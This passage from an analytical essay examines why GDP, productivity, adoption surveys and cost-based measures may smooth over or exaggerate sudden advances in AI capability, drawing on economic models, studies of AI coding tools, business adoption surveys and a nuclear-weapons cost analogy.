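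John Wentworth's essay *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* applies this to AI, where people sometimes cite the smooth growth of real GDP as a reason to expect smooth progress. Wentworth argues that the curve would look smooth even after a huge leap in AI, because statisticians would calculate output using prices from after the leap. Whatever AI had made cheap would then have little weight, and goods it could not make cheaper, such as old master paintings, would dominate. His argument holds for later years but is somewhat overstated for the year of the leap itself, since official US figures use an average of old and new prices for each pair of consecutive years.

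Measuring output at the old prices would not solve the problem. Trammell imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. At today's orange juice prices, output would rise enormously, but the only benefit would be free juice for people at the beach. The price reflects the value of one more carton when juice is scarce, so it is a poor guide to the value of an ocean of it.

### Inventions that lower growth

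New products can lower measured growth even as they make people better off. In an example from Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, people at first consume only food, and the quantity of food grows 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, and the number of performances grows 1% a year. People can enjoy only so much food, so as it becomes abundant they spend a growing share of their money on music. Real growth falls from 5% toward 1%, even though people have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well.

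If the quartets then disappeared, real GDP would fall again. The economy would end up with the same food as one that had never had music, but with a lower real GDP. So real GDP depends on an economy's history as well as on what it can produce.

Trammell's claim is compatible with the usual evidence that GDP tracks prosperity. People in rich countries live better than people in poor ones, and a country is usually better off after decades of growth. But the claim is about two possible futures with different technologies, which those statistics cannot be used to compare. A future with more inventions could have lower measured growth than one with fewer, and forecasts of AI's effect on GDP compare such futures.

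He also shows how real GDP growth could stay steady even if technology advanced explosively. In a model he likens to the market for books, every good eventually becomes free in unlimited quantity, as digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* already have. People then spend on newer goods that are still scarce. Production of each good rises to infinity in turn, but the growth rate of real GDP never changes. He suggests that a similar process may partly explain why growth in the richest countries has been steady for so long.

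Trammell still thinks explosive growth is natural to expect if robots can do everything, including building more robots. Output would then grow at about the robots' reproduction rate times the share of output invested in making them. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and he sees no reason robots could not do better. But he gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources, access to beaches or the human touch, holds growth down permanently. He also gives a one-in-four chance that growth never exceeds ten times today's rate, even with full automation.

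Together, these estimates imply about even odds that growth never exceeds ten times today's rate (roughly Cotra's threshold), although Trammell thinks full automation will probably happen. The numbers are his rough judgments, but they show that an economist can think AI's abilities and measured growth might diverge widely.

### The last tasks matter most

Growth can also lag behind capability because of a *bottleneck task*, one that AI cannot do and that limits the output of a process whose other tasks are automated. The simplest model of this has fixed proportions. Suppose a product requires one hour of work on each of 100 tasks, and 100 workers each do one of them, so together they make one product an hour. AI then takes over a fraction *f* of the tasks and does them instantly, for free and without limit. If the workers it replaces move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1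 − f) workers instead of one:

output = 1 / (1 − f)

| Share of tasks automated | Output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 60% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Increasing the share of tasks automated from 50% to 60% raises output from 2 to 2.5. Going from 90% to 95% raises it from 10 to 20, so half as many newly automated tasks add 20 times as much output. Going from 10% to 50% would be a major advance in AI but would not quite double output, whereas going from 98% to 99% would double it.

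Steady progress in AI would therefore look like an acceleration when measured by output. If the automated share rose by ten points every year, output would grow 11% in the first year and 100% in the ninth. By Christiano's test this would be a slow takeoff, because output would double between the end of the second year and the end of the sixth. An economist who saw only the output figures might well conclude that AI had suddenly improved in the ninth year.

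The model generously assumes that automated tasks cost nothing and that displaced workers can do whatever work is left. If those workers could not switch, the remaining tasks would have no more people than before, and output would stay at 1 even with 99% of the tasks automated. But the model also assumes that no task can make up for a shortage of another, which is too strict for a whole economy. If live concerts stayed expensive, people could listen to more recordings instead.

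### Weak links and Acemoglu's estimate

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. It is zero in the fixed-proportions model. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that it is above zero but well below one. Tasks are then "weak links," meaning that even if output of every task but one were unlimited, total output would be finite and determined by the remaining task.

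Jones and Tonetti used this model to estimate how much of past US growth came from automation. Machines improved at automated tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. They estimate that 87% of the growth in private businesses' productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. To decide which tasks firms had automated and when, they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic, and they describe the numbers as preliminary.

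One of their results is that when technology improves gradually, a firm switches from a worker to a machine at the point where the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. Automation can therefore spread through many tasks before measured productivity rises much. A sudden advance would raise productivity at once, because the new machine would already be much cheaper than the worker when the firm adopted it.

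Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, letting automation speed up research as well as production. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth does not explode until around 2060, when the last weak links are gone.

Daron Acemoglu's near-term estimate is lower still. Jones and Tonetti report that he expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. He multiplies the share of work that AI affects, roughly 5%, by the average cost saving on that work, roughly 14%, which gives a gain of about 0.7% over ten years. In the fixed-proportions model, automating 5% of tasks at no cost would raise output by about 5%, or seven times as much.

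Acemoglu and people who expect explosive growth disagree mainly about how many tasks AI will take over and how cheaply it will do them, and less about weak links. Acemoglu assumes that AI affects a small share of the economy and cuts costs there modestly. Jones and Tonetti assume that the set of automated tasks keeps growing and the machines keep improving. Aghion and Bunel used different values for the share and the saving, and estimated 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. A forecast of GDP growth therefore depends on an assumption about AI's future ability, so it isn't independent evidence of that ability.

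### Seventeen times the code, 30% more releases

Software can be used to test the bottleneck idea because programmers leave a record of each step from writing code to releasing a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and combines their public records with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools. It compares each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had AI tools.

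The table gives the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of work | After adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
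| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3× |

A 180% rise in commits thus became a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for review. A simple two-stage calculation shows what that implies. If code and review matter equally:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

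The exponents follow from the elasticity of 0.25. If the amount of review stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by 17 raises output by 26%, and so does unlimited code. An AI tool that improved from doubling a programmer's code to multiplying it by 17 would therefore increase the number of finished products by only about 4%.

Some of the gap between code and releases may have other causes. AI can write long-winded code, so 17 times as many lines may not contain 17 times as much useful work, and a release may contain more features than it used to. The developers also chose when to adopt AI, perhaps as they started a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by testing for differences in activity before adoption and applying the same method to tools without AI, and their results held up.

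Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same pattern inside companies. Their data cover 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. After a firm adopted coding agents, its programmers produced 30% more lines of code, 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. The number of finished tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also found no sign that finished tasks had become larger, which would have hidden an increase in output. The effects they found on code are smaller than those Demirer and colleagues found, probably because Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, where some employees used the tools little or not at all.

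Chen and Stratton trace the bottleneck to code review. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume by 30%, but not software releases*, the average time between submitting a change and merging it rose by 49%. Reviewers asked for corrections almost twice as often, and the share of employees who took part in review rose by 14%. Firms moved people toward the bottleneck, as the fixed-proportions model assumes, but by March 2026 this had not been enough to raise output noticeably.

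Even finished software may not be used. Demirer and colleagues examined Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may take time to find them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The data also omit software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have helped more.

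Software is also the field where generative AI is most advanced, so these results may not hold elsewhere. Even in software, though, they make it hard to infer AI's ability from final output. By early 2026, AI left about 23% of the comments on code in the firms Chen and Stratton studied, and people still did most of the reviewing. If a later model became reliable enough to approve changes by itself, the backlog of unreviewed code could turn into releases within months. A modest improvement in one skill would then raise output sharply, after years in which much larger improvements in writing code had barely affected it.

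## How slow adoption delays and smooths the measures

The companies that Chen and Stratton studied bought coding agents faster than they could reorganize code review, and were still catching up in March 2026. An *adoption lag* is the delay between a technology being able to do a job and people using it widely for that job. Use, revenue, employment and output begin to reflect an advance in AI only after part of this delay. The lag also spreads the effects of the advance over several years, so a sudden leap in ability can look like gradual change in these measures.

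### Why a working system can sit unused

Suppose a new model can settle home insurance claims as well as a trained adjuster. An insurer's managers have to hear about it, learn what it can do and compare its cost with adjusters' pay. If it looks worthwhile, they have to redesign the work by digitizing old files, deciding which claims still need a person and retraining staff. A regulator may want evidence that the model treats customers fairly. The managers may run it alongside human adjusters for a year before they trust it with the company's money. The developer also needs enough computing power to serve every insurer that wants the model.

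Some of these causes are already slowing the use of AI. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that 19% of monthly users of the business version of ChatGPT have never tried its data analysis tool, and 12% have never used search. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), found that operating costs such as token payments had limited AI use for about 20% of respondents. Institutions can delay adoption for much longer. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the people involved know its drawbacks.

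The length of the lag depends partly on the technology. The insurer runs a trial because the model might make expensive mistakes, and a more reliable model would need a shorter trial. An advance in AI can therefore both increase the work AI could do and shorten the wait before people use it.

### Evidence from earlier technologies

In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared computers, which had so far done little for measured productivity, with electric motors. Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. They took roughly another two decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s.

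A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine, through shafts and belts that hung from the ceiling. Many owners who bought electric motors replaced the engine and kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order that materials moved through the plant and stop one without stopping the rest. Getting the full benefit often required a new building, and few owners would tear down a working factory. David attributed about half of the 1920s speedup in manufacturing productivity growth to the spread of these motors. Electricity was also getting cheaper, which accounts for part of the forty-year delay.

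In "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies from the past two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. They attribute at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in adoption. Because the inventions were the same everywhere, national income would have been a poor measure of what they could do.

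Neither result is a forecast for AI. Comin and Hobijn's 45 years is how long countries took to start using a technology, and many of those countries were poor. ChatGPT needed no new power lines, and OpenAI reported that it grew from 1 million users in 2022 to more than 800 million weekly users about three years later. But starting to use a chatbot is more like replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor than like rebuilding the factory around electric motors.

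Rebuilding can even make productivity appear to fall. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021). Suppose a company with 100 employees produces $10 million of goods a year. It takes ten of them off production for a year to reorganize its records and retrain colleagues to work with AI. Output falls to $9 million with the same number of hours, so measured productivity drops 10%. The ten employees have built something worth perhaps $1 million, but national statistics leave out most investment of this kind. The next year all 100 return to production, and with AI they make $12 million of goods:

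| Year | Measured output | Output including the reorganization |
|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | $10 million |
| During | $9 million | $10 million |
| After | $12 million | $12 million |

Measured productivity falls 10% and then rises 33%, while true productivity stays level and then rises 20%. The graph of measured productivity is therefore shaped like a J. When Brynjolfsson and his colleagues counted the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software, their figure for US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official one. A dip doesn't prove that gains are coming, because a company that reorganized around a useless technology would have the same figures for the first two years.

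### How an S-curve flattens a jump

Suppose the share of paid work that AI could do has been rising by 2 percentage points a year, and a new model adds 20 points at once. On this measure the model is ten years ahead of the trend, which is enough to count as a moderate discontinuity. Now suppose that use of the new ability follows the standard S-shaped curve, and that going from 10% to 90% of its eventual users takes T years. The most that the jump can add to use in a single year is:

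largest one-year gain = jump × (9^(1/T) − 1) / (9^(1/T) + 1)

The 9 comes from the odds at the 10% and 90% points of the curve, which are 1 to 9 and 9 to 1. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that 1% of eventual users start on the day of release.

| Years from 10% to 90% of users | Largest one-year gain in use | Equivalent in years of trend | Years until the steepest point |
|---|---|---|---|
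| 10 | 2.2 points | 1.1 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 4.3 points | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 10 points | 5 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 16 points | 8 | 1.0 |

With a ten-year adoption curve, use would rise by about 4.2 points in its fastest year instead of the usual 2. A researcher with only the usage figures would see progress about one year ahead of trend, more than a decade after the model came out. With a two-year curve, the researcher would see a five-year jump, which falls short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

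Even a larger leap might not cause a sharp rise in use. For use to gain 20 points in one year on the ten-year curve, the model would have to add about 183 points of task share, which is impossible because the share cannot exceed 100%. On the two-year curve, a leap of 40 points would be enough. The speed of adoption therefore matters at least as much as the size of the leap.

The same curve can also make AI seem to advance when it hasn't. On the ten-year curve, the jump adds 0.1 points to use in the first year and 2.2 in the eleventh, although AI has not improved in between. Real adoption is messier because new models keep arriving. You and Bye say growth is often a series of stacked S-curves, and consider it an open question whether each new level of ability starts its own curve. If it does, the curves overlap, and total use may rise smoothly even when every model was a large advance. Patwardhan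 and colleagues built GDPval partly to avoid this problem.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys 1.2 million businesses in rotation, 200,000 at a time, and publishes results every two weeks. Since November 2025 it has asked whether a business used AI in any of its functions in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultant Kent Applied, gives 17.3% for the first half of November 2025, 21.8% for late July 2026 and 24.6% for early October. The share rose 2.5 points in the first 22 weeks and 4.8 points in the next 24.

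If every business eventually uses AI, growth at this average pace implies an S-curve that takes almost nine years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. If only half of them ever do, it takes a little over six. Less than a year of data is weak evidence for a curve that long, but the estimates are closer to the top row of the table than to the bottom.

Companies have also been fairly good at predicting their own adoption. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and actual use at the end of June was in line with that. More than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and 21.7% did by late June. Such accuracy would be surprising if companies adopted AI suddenly in response to new models. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025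 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later.

The sharpest jump in the Census figures came from a change in the questionnaire. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and TechInformed notes that the broader wording that replaced it almost doubled the reported share. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that the wording changed again on October 19, 2026, following an executive order. The survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Reported use went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference. Using data from the oldest wording, Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, estimates that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August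 2024, although he chose the date by fitting the data and calls the result exploratory.

A yes-or-no question about AI use also doesn't measure how much AI a business uses. A plumbing company that used a chatbot to write one email counts the same as a bank with a thousand agents. In the first quarter of 2026, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic nearly doubled to around $55 billion, while the share of firms using AI rose by about two percentage points.

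The share also depends heavily on who answers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights firms by number of employees, which raises the figure because large firms use AI more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a survey of individuals, and *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of people who had completed a Goldman Sachs training program for small businesses.

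| Who was asked | When | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses (Census) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US individuals, generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Executives in four countries | published February 2026 | 69% |
| Goldman Sachs program alumni | August 2026 | 86% |
| McKinsey's respondents | May to June 2026 | nearly 90% |

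McKinsey's respondents and the Goldman Sachs alumni are probably more interested in AI than most managers. Even among the alumni who used AI, only 18% had fully integrated it into their main operations. The Census figure is the best of these for tracking change, because the sample represents all US employers and the question stayed the same for nearly a year.

### Use rises faster than profits

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40% of respondents at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue reported that they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%. But the share of all respondents who attributed any of their organization's operating profit to AI was 37%, about the same as in 2025, and only 6% both called the effect significant and put it at 5% of profit or more. Eight in ten thought that AI had made them personally more productive.

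Profits from AI may have changed even though the figure stayed at 37%, because a company that credited AI with 1% of its profit last year and 4% this year would count the same both times. Respondents' estimates are also rough, as their predictions about jobs show. In 2025, 32% expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but only about half that share reported a reduction in 2026.

Other executives report even less effect. Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA* (2026) reports that 89% of the firms in an NBER survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia had seen no effect on labor productivity in the previous three years. Firms would give this answer if they were early in a J-curve, but also if AI did not work well enough to matter.

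### Slow to spread, or not yet good enough?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor the lag explanation. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they predict that "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages: developers improve a model, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws change to accommodate them. Different constraints slow each stage, and a better model removes only some of them. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan estimates that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

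Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast does not depend on AI being weak, so they tell readers not to change their minds when a new model disappoints or impresses. That makes the theory hard to test with news about models, but adoption records could count against it. If banks and hospitals handed whole processes to AI within a year or two of a model first passing realistic tests of that work, the later stages would evidently be faster than the two expect. They plan to turn their testing project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early-warning system for when agents become capable enough to have large effects. They acknowledge that reaching that point would put much more pressure on their claims about other barriers.

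Dwarkesh Patel, a writer and podcast host, thinks slow adoption is mostly an excuse. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he writes, "If these models were actually like humans on a server, they'd diffuse incredibly quickly." Skilled immigrants join companies and start work without anyone redesigning the economy. An AI with the same abilities should be easier to take on, since it could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer could run more copies of a good one without risking a bad hire. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel expects that companies would pay trillions for AI that could replace them.

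Patel thinks models lack the ability to learn on the job. A biologist he met spends part of her time looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel objects that another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that most jobs contain a hundred such small judgments, which change from day to day, so training a model separately for each would cost more than it saved.

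Patel overstates the shortfall. He puts AI developers' revenue four orders of magnitude below knowledge workers' pay of $30 trillion, but a few weeks later OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $30 billion, only three orders of magnitude below that pay. He also expected AI models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and the combined run rate had already passed $100 billion by the autumn of 2026.

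The comparison with new employees is also limited, because companies already have managers, contracts and insurance designed for people, and courts know what to do when an employee causes harm. An AI with a person's abilities might still need new rules on liability before a hospital could use it as a doctor. Patel's argument works better for remote jobs with little legal responsibility. He would be wrong if an AI could learn such a job as a person does and cost less than the salary, but companies with vacancies still didn't use it for years.

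No current system allows that test, but the revenue from existing models offers a partial one. You and Bye argue that if benchmark scores and revenue both grow quickly until August 2027, and revenue passes $300 billion a year, AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even without further progress. Revenue growth without further progress would show that much of the missing revenue was due to slow adoption. If sales of an unchanged model leveled off within months, Patel's explanation would be more plausible.

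OpenAI blames the way people use its products. It calls the gap between what AI tools can do and "how typical users are using them" the *capability overhang*. Its evidence is mostly the amount of computing power customers use for the model's reasoning. The average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as much as the typical subscriber to ChatGPT's Plus plan, and people in leading countries use three times as much as people in lagging ones. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang more broadly, as the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it. These figures do not measure that gap.

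Critics doubt that people would get much value from the features they don't use. heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that people who have never used data analysis may not need it in their work. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), calls the idea of such a gap a way to "avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning that OpenAI has not yet made something most people want to use often.

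Some of the overhang is real, however. Narayanan and Kapoor report that hardly anyone was using reasoning models nearly a year after they came out, and that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. Users could have had these models earlier by changing a setting. A company could test the rest of OpenAI's claim by training a randomly chosen half of its staff to use the advanced tools. If those employees went back to simple questions, or used the tools but finished no more work, the obstacle would not be a lack of skill. Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, as saying that workers give AI tasks that are either too small or too big. Giving a model a task that is too big also helps users find out what it cannot do.

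Programming fits more than one of these explanations. Patel excludes it from his complaint, and sales of coding agents have grown rapidly, as he would expect where models are good enough. But programmers can adopt AI unusually easily, because they often choose their own tools, can test the code and need no license. Even so, Demirer and colleagues found that much more code had led to only 30% more releases, which suggests reorganization is slow in programming too.

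Comparing occupations would be more informative. Gan's scores for what AI can do account for only about a quarter of the variation in how much white-collar occupations use Claude. The rest includes errors in the scores, differences in regulation and habit, and abilities the scores missed. A researcher could pair occupations in which models do equally well on graded tests but only one has strict licensing or legal liability, then track how quickly each adopts AI. If the regulated occupations fell years behind, the delay would come from institutions. If both kept using AI little, the more likely cause would be something the tests leave out, such as learning on the job.

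## Whether economic units show or hide sudden advances

The first nuclear weapons were an enormous leap in explosive power per kilogram but no clear advance in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rates each explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. The early chemical explosives were all within about three times the strength of TNT, and progress up to the 1940s was slow. Explosives would have taken about 7,000 more years on an exponential trend, or more than 3,000 on a linear one, to reach the level of Fat Man, the bomb US forces dropped on Nagasaki in 1945.

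AI Impacts also estimated what it cost to buy the explosive energy of one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bomb, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, including the cost of developing them | $111,000 |
| Nuclear weapons in a 2013 US plan | $400 |

The evidence for these costs is thin. The $16,800 figure relies on a story that Fat Man's pilot told an admiral, just before takeoff, that the bomb had cost about $25 million. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out the rest of the bomb, and the 2013 plan probably included some refurbished weapons. AI Impacts also lacked a long series of earlier prices, so it couldn't calculate a discontinuity in years. But there is no sign in the figures that nuclear weapons were cheaper per ton than conventional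 explosives in the 1940s. If the last row is roughly right, nuclear weapons became far cheaper over the following decades.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that energy per dollar is the better measure if the goal is cheap explosives rather than light ones. But strategists defending a city in 1945 also needed to know the destructive power per plane, which cost per ton did not show. If a bomber carried ten tons of ordinary bombs, delivering 20,000 tons of explosive took 2,000 flights, while the nuclear bomb Fat Man delivered the same energy in one. Comparing energy overstates the difference, because the area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy. By area, one Fat Man was worth about 740 one-ton bombs, or 74 flights. Air defenses that shot down nine bombers in ten would have blunted a raid of 74 planes, but a single nuclear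 bomber that got through could still destroy a city.

The cost of destroying a city might have shown a sudden advance, because it includes planes, fuel and crews, and one flight needs far fewer of these than 74 do. According to a Brookings Institution study quoted by AI Impacts, by 1950 people considered nuclear weapons relatively inexpensive, "a bigger bang for a buck", though nobody had validated this. They may have been right about the cost of a bombing campaign even if the explosive itself was no cheaper.

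The same distinction applies to AI. Suppose an AI system did a year of a laboratory's research in a week, at the same cost as the researchers. The cost per discovery would not change, and neither would any measure of labor saved per dollar. But the laboratory would have its results 51 weeks sooner, which would matter a great deal to a rival laboratory.

### A project with twenty steps

An economic unit can also show a jump when the technology has improved smoothly. One reason is that employers pay for finished work, and a long project can fail at any step. If each step has the same chance of success, one mistake ruins the result, and nobody catches it, then:

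chance of finishing the project = (chance of getting each step right)^(number of steps)

| Chance of getting each step right | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A model whose success rate per step rises from 95% to 99% gains four points on a test of single steps, but its success rate on 20-step projects rises from 36% to 82%. An employer who requires an 80% success rate before delegating would go from giving the model none of these projects to giving it all of them.

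Something similar may have happened with *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game in which the player must survive a long series of choices. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) usually rises by about seven points in six months.

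Real projects succeed more often than the formula predicts, because people check each other's work. If a reviewer catches and fixes four mistakes in five, a model that is right 95% of the time is effectively right 99% of the time. A company could therefore get the jump from 36% to 82% by adding such a reviewer, without changing the model. The AI critic in the newer Remote Labor Index setup does this kind of checking, which is one reason changes in the test conditions matter so much there.

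Epoch AI's tests on its own work show what progress looks like just below such a threshold. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards they apply to human staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published the following month after two newer models had come out, reports that still none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee. The partial scores suggest that AI is two-thirds of the way to that standard, but a count of the jobs AI could take over at Epoch would be zero. If models fixed their remaining faults at a steady pace, that count could rise from zero to most of the jobs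 in a short time.

### When AI's price passes the worker's

A steady fall in price can also cause a sudden jump in the amount of labor replaced. Suppose a worker costs $40 an hour, and the price of an AI that does the job equally well falls steadily from $50 an hour to $30 over two years. An employer who considers only cost keeps the worker until the AI's price reaches $40, at the end of the first year, and then switches completely. The share of human labor replaced goes from zero to 100% at that point.

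Larger price changes elsewhere would not show up in the number of hours replaced. An earlier fall from $500 to $50 an hour would have been a tenfold improvement but would have replaced nobody. A later fall from $30 to $3 would save the employer money but replace no more hours in that job unless the lower price created more demand.

Robots can do a lot of work that people still do more cheaply. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, though mostly in limited settings. These tasks take up 34% of working hours. But robots are competitive with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if their prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Over the past half century, robots' abilities have grown steadily, and each year they have become able to do about 2% of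 the physical work that was previously beyond them. A new manufacturing method that made robots much cheaper could raise the 0.3% abruptly, even if robots gained no new abilities.

The price and ability of language models sometimes change at very different speeds. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments, at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The two models came out less than three months apart. If the figures hold up outside OpenAI, any job that the old model did well enough, but at twice the cost of a person, would now be cheaper with AI. A measure of profitable automation could therefore rise sharply between two models with similar test scores.

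### What averaging smooths and what it doesn't

Most economic measures combine many jobs, each with its own threshold for switching to AI. Suppose 100 equally large jobs pay wages spread evenly between $10 and $110 an hour. AI can do all of them, and its hourly price falls by $10 a year. Each job switches from people to AI all at once, but the share of jobs in which AI is cheaper rises steadily by ten percentage points a year.

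Gains in reliability average out across projects in the same way. Suppose projects range from one step to 1,000 and are spread evenly across doublings in length, so that as many have 10 to 20 steps as have 100 to 200. If a model's error rate per step halves every year, the longest project it usually finishes doubles in length every year. Going from one step to 1,000 takes about ten doublings, so the share of projects the model usually finishes rises by about ten percentage points a year.

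Both examples depend on the thresholds being spread out. If half of the 100 jobs paid between $38 and $42, AI would take over 50 of them in the few months when its price passed through that range. Overcoming an obstacle shared by many jobs would have a similar effect. Dwarkesh Patel thinks that most jobs require learning from experience, which current models cannot do. If he is right, gradual progress on that skill could make a large share of jobs automatable at about the same time. As in the bottleneck model of output, the size of the jump would depend on how much work lacked only that skill to be automatable.

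Averaging does not hide a sudden advance across all tasks. If a model's error rate fell overnight from 5% per step to 0.6%, or three halvings, the share of projects it usually finished would rise at once by about 30 percentage points. Tests of ability would show that rise immediately, while use and revenue would reflect it gradually over the years of adoption.

A leap in one narrow field is much easier to miss. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing a test's subjects by their share of GDP or from the O*NET list, because AI's effects are so uneven. They add that many tasks are not worth the price of the best models. Their test therefore covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and AI that improves AI. Suppose that chip designers earn 0.1% of all pay. An AI that could suddenly do all their work would add 0.1 percentage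 points to the task share, although faster chip design could speed up everything else that AI does.

Choosing fields by expected importance makes the researcher's forecast part of the measure. A leap in a field that nobody expected to matter would go unrecorded, whereas GDP weights include every kind of paid work. Non-economic indexes can also hide a leap in one field, because they average across fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on ECI overall, but its scores in single fields ranged from a record 170 in mathematics to 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

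### Crashing waves or rising tides

Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech tested whether AI improves across many tasks at once or suddenly masters one group after another. They plotted models' success rates against the time each task takes a person. If the curve is steep, a model succeeds at nearly all short tasks and almost no long ones, and each better model moves the drop toward longer tasks. People whose tasks lie in the range the drop crosses would see AI go from useless to competent within months, which the researchers call a crashing wave. If the curve is flat, each better model raises success a little on tasks of every length, like a rising tide.

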